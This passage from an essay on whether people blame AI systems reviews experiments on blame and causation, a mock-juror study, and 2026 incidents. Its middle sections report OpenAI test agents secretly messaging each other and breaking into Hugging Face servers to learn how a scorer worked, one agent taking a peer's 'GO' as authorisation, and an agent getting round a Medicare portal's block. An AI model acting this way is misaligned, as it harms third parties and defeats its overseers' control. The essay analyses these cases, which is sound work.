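People who think blaming machines makes sense are the ones who blame them. This is roughly what Strawson would lead us to expect of people who exempt machines, but it is also close to a truism. The evidence is also only a correlation. In their third study, Lima and colleagues tried and failed to change how autonomous the system seemed, then identified the importance of people's opinions by reading the reasons participants had written down. So we don't know whether persuading someone that machines are blameable would make them blame one.

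### Separating blame from cause

Lima and colleagues use Strawson's term "reactive attitudes" for their participants' ratings. But they deliberately left "blame" undefined to learn how ordinary people use the word. Participants could therefore have followed the instructions while using "blame" only to mean that something caused the harm, as when people blame frost for a burst pipe.

One remedy is to ask about cause and blame separately. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments in which British and American participants read about an AI system that makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. They rated the system and the user from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how far each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame. About 160 people took part in the main comparison, which varied which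 decisions the user made and which the system made. The table gives the average ratings.

| Who decided | AI: cause | AI: blame | User: cause | User: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 47 | 82 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 74 | 51 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 73 | 48 | 49 |

When the system only followed orders, participants rated its causal role as substantial but its blame as noticeably lower. When it chose to hack, its blame rating rose almost to the level of its causal rating. Participants therefore distinguished causation from blame, and their blame depended on who had made the choice. Giving the system a sinister goal of its own, getting money to gain power, made no further difference.

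The blame rating of 47 for an obedient system is still puzzling, because participants who considered it a mere tool should have given it almost no moral blame. Perhaps they thought it should have refused, as chatbots often do when users ask for help with a crime, or perhaps some of them still used "blame" in a causal sense. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) summarises an experiment by Furlough and colleagues that makes the second explanation more likely. Participants gave a robot without autonomy about as much blame as they gave to environmental factors, and gave an autonomous robot almost as much as a person. Nobody resents environmental factors, so such scales must at least partly measure causal blame.

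The questions may also prompt participants to assign blame. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a 2025 article on how people blame owners and their property, suggests that participants who have only one possible culprit to rate may take the chance to blame it. In its experiments, participants were asked about both the owner and the property, and they never blamed the property more than its owner.

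In an earlier study of 50 people, Carro and Lagnado also asked for reasons. Twenty-six per cent of the explanations mentioned what the parties intended or could foresee, 20 per cent mentioned autonomy, and 18 per cent mentioned broken norms. Friedman and Millett's students rarely gave such reasons for blaming a computer. People's views of machines may have changed since 1995, but the stories also differ, since the radiation computer made an error and the AI system chose to rob people.

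None of these scales measures whether a participant would be less angry after an apology, or would have anything to forgive. Some also confuse blame with punishment by including both in the same measure. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, describe one study in which Waytz and colleagues asked whether an engineer should be "punished" after an accident and whether the self-driving vehicle should be "destroyed". A person who doesn't blame the vehicle could still want it destroyed because it is dangerous, just as a climber throws away a frayed rope.

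### Whether people get less of the blame

If companies can hide behind their machines, people who blame the machine should tend to blame the humans less. Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* (2025) found a similar pattern. Its three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine act independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. In the third study, blaming one more went with blaming the other less. But the humans in these stories worked alongside the machine and hadn't built or sold it, so the studies don't directly test whether manufacturers escape blame.

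Minjoo Joo hypothesized that people give AI systems a greater share of the blame when they think the systems have human-like minds, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024). Carro and Lagnado report that Joo's experiments supported this, and that people also held the human less accountable.

Kneer and Stuart claim to have found that blame shifts from a company to its robot. Participants thought it was more wrong for the farming company to use the simplest robot than the sophisticated ones, but the corresponding effect on how much they *blamed* the company fell just short of statistical significance. Even if that effect is real, it may not show a transfer of blame. Putting a robot that has no concept of human health in charge of a dangerous fertiliser is more careless than choosing one that understands the risk, so the company may simply have done something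 worse.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report an effect in the opposite direction. In four studies with 1,801 participants, a two-member team at a bank makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and the story doesn't reveal which member caused it. Participants rated a human member's responsibility on a 100-point scale and held that person more responsible if the other member was an AI system than if it was another human. The difference was 7 points in the first study and between 9 and 14 in the others. When participants imagined themselves as the bank employee, they also took more responsibility if their teammate was an AI system, by about 10 points in the final study.

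Nyilasy and colleagues trace this to the belief that an AI system has less autonomy than a person. Participants' views about whether the system had a mind did not explain the result, which is hard to reconcile with Joo's account. All the studies concern bank loans, and Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister them, meaning they didn't publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They also measured responsibility, which a conscientious employee may accept without thinking anyone should resent her.

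These results conflict less than they seem to. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew that the AI system had chosen to hack. The bank's employees didn't know who had made the mistake, and when people don't know, they seem to assume that the human had more say. Besides, Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. An AI system could take some blame away from an employee who would otherwise have worked alone, but less than a human colleague would have.

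Carro and Lagnado likewise found, when they swapped the roles in their story, that participants blamed a human more than an AI system for doing the same thing. When they added the system's developer to the story, participants considered the developer an important cause and reduced the causal role of the user, but not that of the AI system. So we can't assume that blaming a machine reduces the blame on its maker. The blame on a user or an employee may change more than the blame on the company.

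### Punishment that doesn't satisfy

Danaher worried that when a robot causes harm, people will want somebody punished even if nobody deserves it. Ungless and colleagues think people may want to punish the AI system itself, and warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law leaves that wish unmet. They present no new data, and they say researchers have barely studied what the public expects. The findings they review are hard to reconcile.

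In earlier work by Lima and colleagues, participants said they wanted to punish AI systems. But they were mostly unwilling to let the systems have any assets or independence, so it is unclear what punishment could take away. They also doubted that punishment would deter a system or give it what it deserved, and thought that at most it could reform the system.

Ferdig and Mishra tested behaviour instead of opinions. When a computer program split a shared fund unfairly, participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the program's share. They later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. Because punishing the program cost them money, their response is better evidence of a punitive impulse than a rating on a scale. But like a driver who kicks a car that won't start, they couldn't fully defend the impulse when they thought about it.

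Ungless and colleagues say that it doesn't matter for their purposes whether an AI system is truly culpable, because people's wish to punish depends on how the system seems to them. That is reasonable for predicting what the public will demand, but less helpful to a court or a company deciding whether to go along with the demand.

They also quote the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's argument that victims can't choose to get satisfaction from punishing somebody other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Even if this is true, punishing the apparent cause might not satisfy them either. Eng and Yam tested whether it does in a series of experiments, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment* (2026). People saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them, but felt less sense of justice afterwards than people who had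 punished a human. Two follow-up studies reproduced only some of these results.

Eng and Yam examined two possible reasons why people punish, to send a message and to make the wrongdoer suffer. In either case, punishing a machine might well feel hollow, because most people probably doubt that it can understand the message or suffer. Someone who resents a machine may then be treating it as a party to a relationship while suspecting that it has no mind. If so, scrapping a robot in public would be a poor way to fill Danaher's retribution gap, even as a symbolic act.

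### Jurors who can't blame the machine

A court can't do what these participants wanted. In American law an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't bear fault in a lawsuit or pay a victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a preregistered experiment that they reported in November 2026, asked where the blame goes when people who blame an AI system learn this. (The first author is Tin Trung Nguyen, not the philosopher who wrote about climbing ropes.)

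Researchers recruited 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each judged two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the loss of a business's data. The jurors first learned to recognise legal fault by asking whether a party had been careless, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable. They then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that had deployed the AI system, the system's user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system couldn't bear fault, and the jurors divided the fault again.

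In the first round, 36 per cent of the jurors who passed a comprehension check gave the AI system some fault in at least one story. The rest gave it none, even though nobody had yet told them that they couldn't blame it. Some who blamed it sounded as though they were criticising a careless worker. One complained that it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it a smaller share of the fault because it was "up to the deployer to teach it".

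Three jurors happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way at first, and then did quite different things:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror, second round | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror, second round | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror, second round | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror assigned the system's whole share of the fault to the company. The second increased everyone else's share in proportion. The third raised the shares of the victim and the user and left the company with less fault than before.

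Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when fault moves from the AI system to the victim or the user. If the company ought to absorb all of the system's share, fault leaked in 73 per cent of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system. But that figure includes the second juror, whose judgement was not very strange. If we count only cases in which the victim or the user received clearly more than a proportional share, the figure falls to 27 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence that some people redirect blame away from the company. The higher one depends on a view about what the company owes, which Nguyen and colleagues say they don't necessarily hold.

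Courts calculate awards from shares of fault, although the jurors didn't set any awards. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's own share, the first juror's verdict would entitle the victim to $90,000 and the third juror's to only $75,000. If the fault moves to the user instead, the victim may be entitled to just as much but find that the user can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest letting victims recover the whole amount from any careless deployer or user. They admit that this wouldn't help when the fault moves to the victim. In about a quarter of the judgements, it moved to the victim alone.

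In the last round, the researchers showed jurors what their percentages meant in dollars. Many also learned of a rule that would sharply change who had to pay if fault crossed a certain threshold. These jurors crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't learned of such a rule. So most jurors don't seem to have chosen their percentages to produce a particular award.

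The experiment is less informative about whether having a machine to blame protects a company. Because the shares had to add up to 100, any fault a juror assigned to the AI system had to be taken from somebody else. A juror who thought the company and the system were both fully to blame couldn't record that. Also, no group judged the stories without the AI system as an option from the start, so we can't tell whether offering that option and then removing it changed where the blame went.

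Jurors who thought the AI systems they use in daily life could plan, or feel pleasure and pain, assigned only slightly more fault, if any, to the system in the story. This doesn't necessarily contradict Joo's finding about human-like minds, because Joo studied how people saw the AI system that had done the harm. A juror may think that her own chatbot feels nothing and still decide that an AI system that deleted a business's files should have asked first.

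## Who was held to account when AI systems caused harm

Mock jurors only have to fill in percentages, but after a real incident people have to decide whom to question, who should apologise, who should pay and what to do with the system. In two incidents that came to light in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers although no human had told them to. If people ever blame an AI system instead of the company that runs it, we would expect it in cases like these.

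### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent, a copy of a model working with software tools, had to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's designers hadn't intended. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

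About 1,200 AI agents found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

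The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them, so they looked for clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding a solution or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An AI system did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions. On either account, the agents wanted to pass the test. The attack didn't help them do so, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had got its flag.

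None of these motives is hostility towards Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). But people resent indifference as well as hostility.

Much in the agents' written reasoning looks like indifference. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One carried on because the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it". Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. A third asked the other agents about emailing the owner of a private dataset for permission to see it. An agent that had found and shared login details for Hugging Face vetoed the email because it might manipulate a real person. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues searched, a handful of agents considered alerting a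 human, but none tried to.

These agents wrote down the relevant objection and carried on, which is better evidence of disregard than the story of Tesber, the ruthless taxi, because Tesber may only have attached a label to an obstacle. Several agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for other agents, so they seem to have been able to put other interests ahead of their own scores, but agents rarely did so for Hugging Face.

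A model's written reasoning may not reveal what led it to act, and there are other reasons to be careful. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as the authorisation it needed. The first agent seems to have been at least partly confused about who was in charge. A person in the same position might plead that they thought a superior had approved, but that would be a poor excuse if the supposed superior was just another candidate in the same exam.

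The agents' conduct also varied with their circumstances. Some refused to take part after seeing what the others were doing. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. If the disregard largely disappears when the instructions change, it is hard to call it a settled part of the model's character. Many people also behave better once their employer has explained the rules, but they don't usually need to be told not to break into another company's systems.

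### Who had to explain

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. All the agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's central coordinators had stopped running by the morning of 12 July, so nobody could have confronted them. The investigators learned about the agents' reasons from transcripts, much as accident investigators use a flight recorder.

Wijk and colleagues also needed AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. One of the models they used was GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. We would think it absurd if the police asked a burglar's accomplice to summarise the evidence. Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI analysts were often unreliable, which is how you would describe an instrument you doubted.

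OpenAI had to explain a different set of failures. It admits that it hadn't run its existing monitoring system on these tests, and says that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was. In a longer technical report, OpenAI (2026) adds that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises these findings as a failure to act on several warnings.

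Whoever decided which tests to monitor could have decided differently, and we can ask them why they didn't. But the outside investigation wasn't designed to answer that question. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focused on a single week in July, and did not cover the company's own investigation or planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The public therefore has an independent account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but depends mainly on OpenAI to learn why the company didn't stop them.

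This is a milder version of the worry that machines will shield their makers from blame. OpenAI didn't claim that the agents were responsible instead of the company, and it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". But readers may pay less attention to a decision not to switch on a monitor than to a message board full of scheming agents, because the agents are more exciting to read about.

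### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had blocked some of the agent's requests for information, and the agent found a way round the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor.

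Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government health portal "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", a phrase people usually use about a pushy person. But he complained to the company. OpenAI had discovered the breach in August and told the government only on 10 September, by emailing a publicly available address. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay, and that Australia expressed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The intrusion had done little damage, but humans were responsible for the delay, which could easily look like a lack of regard for the people affected.

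Altman declined to attend a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, went instead and began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He called the breach accidental. He said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and conceded that its response "was not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In Strawson's terms, he was roughly offering an excuse for the breach and disowning the attitude behind the delay.

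The breach was "accidental" only in the sense that nobody at OpenAI had intended it, since the agent got round a barrier to reach the files. A man whose dog bit the postman might call the bite an accident in the same sense. Kwon's excuse is therefore about the company's will and not the agent's, and none of the complaints about the delay depended on the agent having a will either.

Kwon could also make a promise and be in a position to keep it, which a chatbot usually can't. He told the committee that OpenAI would now notify people affected by a breach even before it fully understood what had happened, so Australians will know whom to reproach if it doesn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said the company had recently alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

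Nobody seems to have been penalised. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the breach broke no current law, that police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI wasn't expected to face consequences. OpenAI did have to fund a review of what its agents had done, and said publicly that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing possible incidents. It had also notified over 100 organisations worldwide.

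In November, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident but didn't publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* explains that the government plans to make AI companies report such incidents and to set up a regulator that can penalise them. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

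Burke's comparison classes AI systems as tools, although they can look for ways around obstacles and a loaded gun can't. The proposed offence doesn't depend on the comparison. British law already makes companies liable for failing to prevent bribery by their employees, who are themselves fit targets of blame. A law can therefore hold a company responsible for what an agent did and leave open whether the agent was responsible too.

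### What OpenAI did to its models

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the internal model that was mainly responsible and locked away its weights. It paused some training of its newest models, extended its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did more tests. It also stepped up training that rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible and for distrusting instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

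OpenAI's response was very close to what Strawson called the objective attitude. The company tried to understand how the behaviour arose and found, for example, that an earlier training run had reinforced more and more elaborate cheating. It then tried to manage the models, change them and guard against them, and it used the word "quarantine", which usually applies to infections. It does use more personal language in places, saying that some agents "walked away" from the group or that one forgot its qualms. But a psychiatrist can describe a patient's qualms in detail while taking a wholly objective attitude to the patient.

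The retraining has a different aim from the scolding of a toddler, which Strawson thought gradually becomes real reproach. A toddler's parents hope the child will come to see why hitting people is wrong and will one day apologise and mean it. OpenAI's plan would succeed if its models reliably stopped at the right point, whether or not they ever understood that they had wronged anyone.

So an institution can respond to a serious incident in detail without resenting the machine involved, but we can't infer from this whether resentment would have been fitting. Prison governors lock up, assess and retrain people whose victims rightly resent them, and they would do the job worse if they resented every prisoner themselves. OpenAI also had practical reasons to treat the model as equipment. It owns the model and can change it directly, and telling the Australian parliament that its agent was sorry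 would have looked ridiculous at best.

### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada came close to saying that its chatbot should be held responsible for its own actions. In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and used the chatbot on the airline's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. Its answer was that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

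In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". That wording is the tribunal's summary, so Air Canada may not have put its position so baldly. The tribunal decided that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

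The result doesn't depend on any view about what chatbots can understand. If a human sales assistant had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, the airline would probably have had to pay too, and we might still have blamed the assistant for not checking. The tribunal's description of the chatbot as part of a website is a claim about the chatbot itself. It is surely right about a customer-service chatbot from 2022, but a small-claims tribunal wasn't trying to classify every later system, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

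California has since barred a similar argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a person or company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system it developed, modified or used can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others share the fault.

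If a company in OpenAI's position were sued under this rule, it couldn't defend itself just by pointing out that no human had told the agents to attack anyone. It would have to address its own conduct, such as what it had monitored and which warnings it had received. It might still win if it had taken every reasonable precaution, so the statute doesn't close every responsibility gap. The statute doesn't deny that AI systems act autonomously, but their autonomy is no defence, just as a parent who left a loaded gun within a teenager's reach can't escape liability by pointing out that the teenager chose to fire it.

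### Legal persons

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. Utah's law forbids public bodies from granting it, and the same section also excludes bodies of water, the weather, plants and animals.

Legal personhood is a poor guide to whether something is a fit target of blame. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, largely to protect it and recognise its importance to Māori, and this doesn't require anyone to think the river can show ill will. A newborn baby is also a legal person, but a dog, which has desires and feelings, is not. Legislators who refuse personhood to AI may simply want to stop companies from shifting liability onto software that has no money to pay damages.

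A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient. A legislature can decide who may own property or appear in court, but its declaration has no effect on whether a system can feel anything. Legislatures have also been badly wrong before about whose complaints deserved a hearing. If an AI system did one day understand what it had done to someone, laws like Utah's would still keep it from being sued, and the victim would still need a defendant who could pay.
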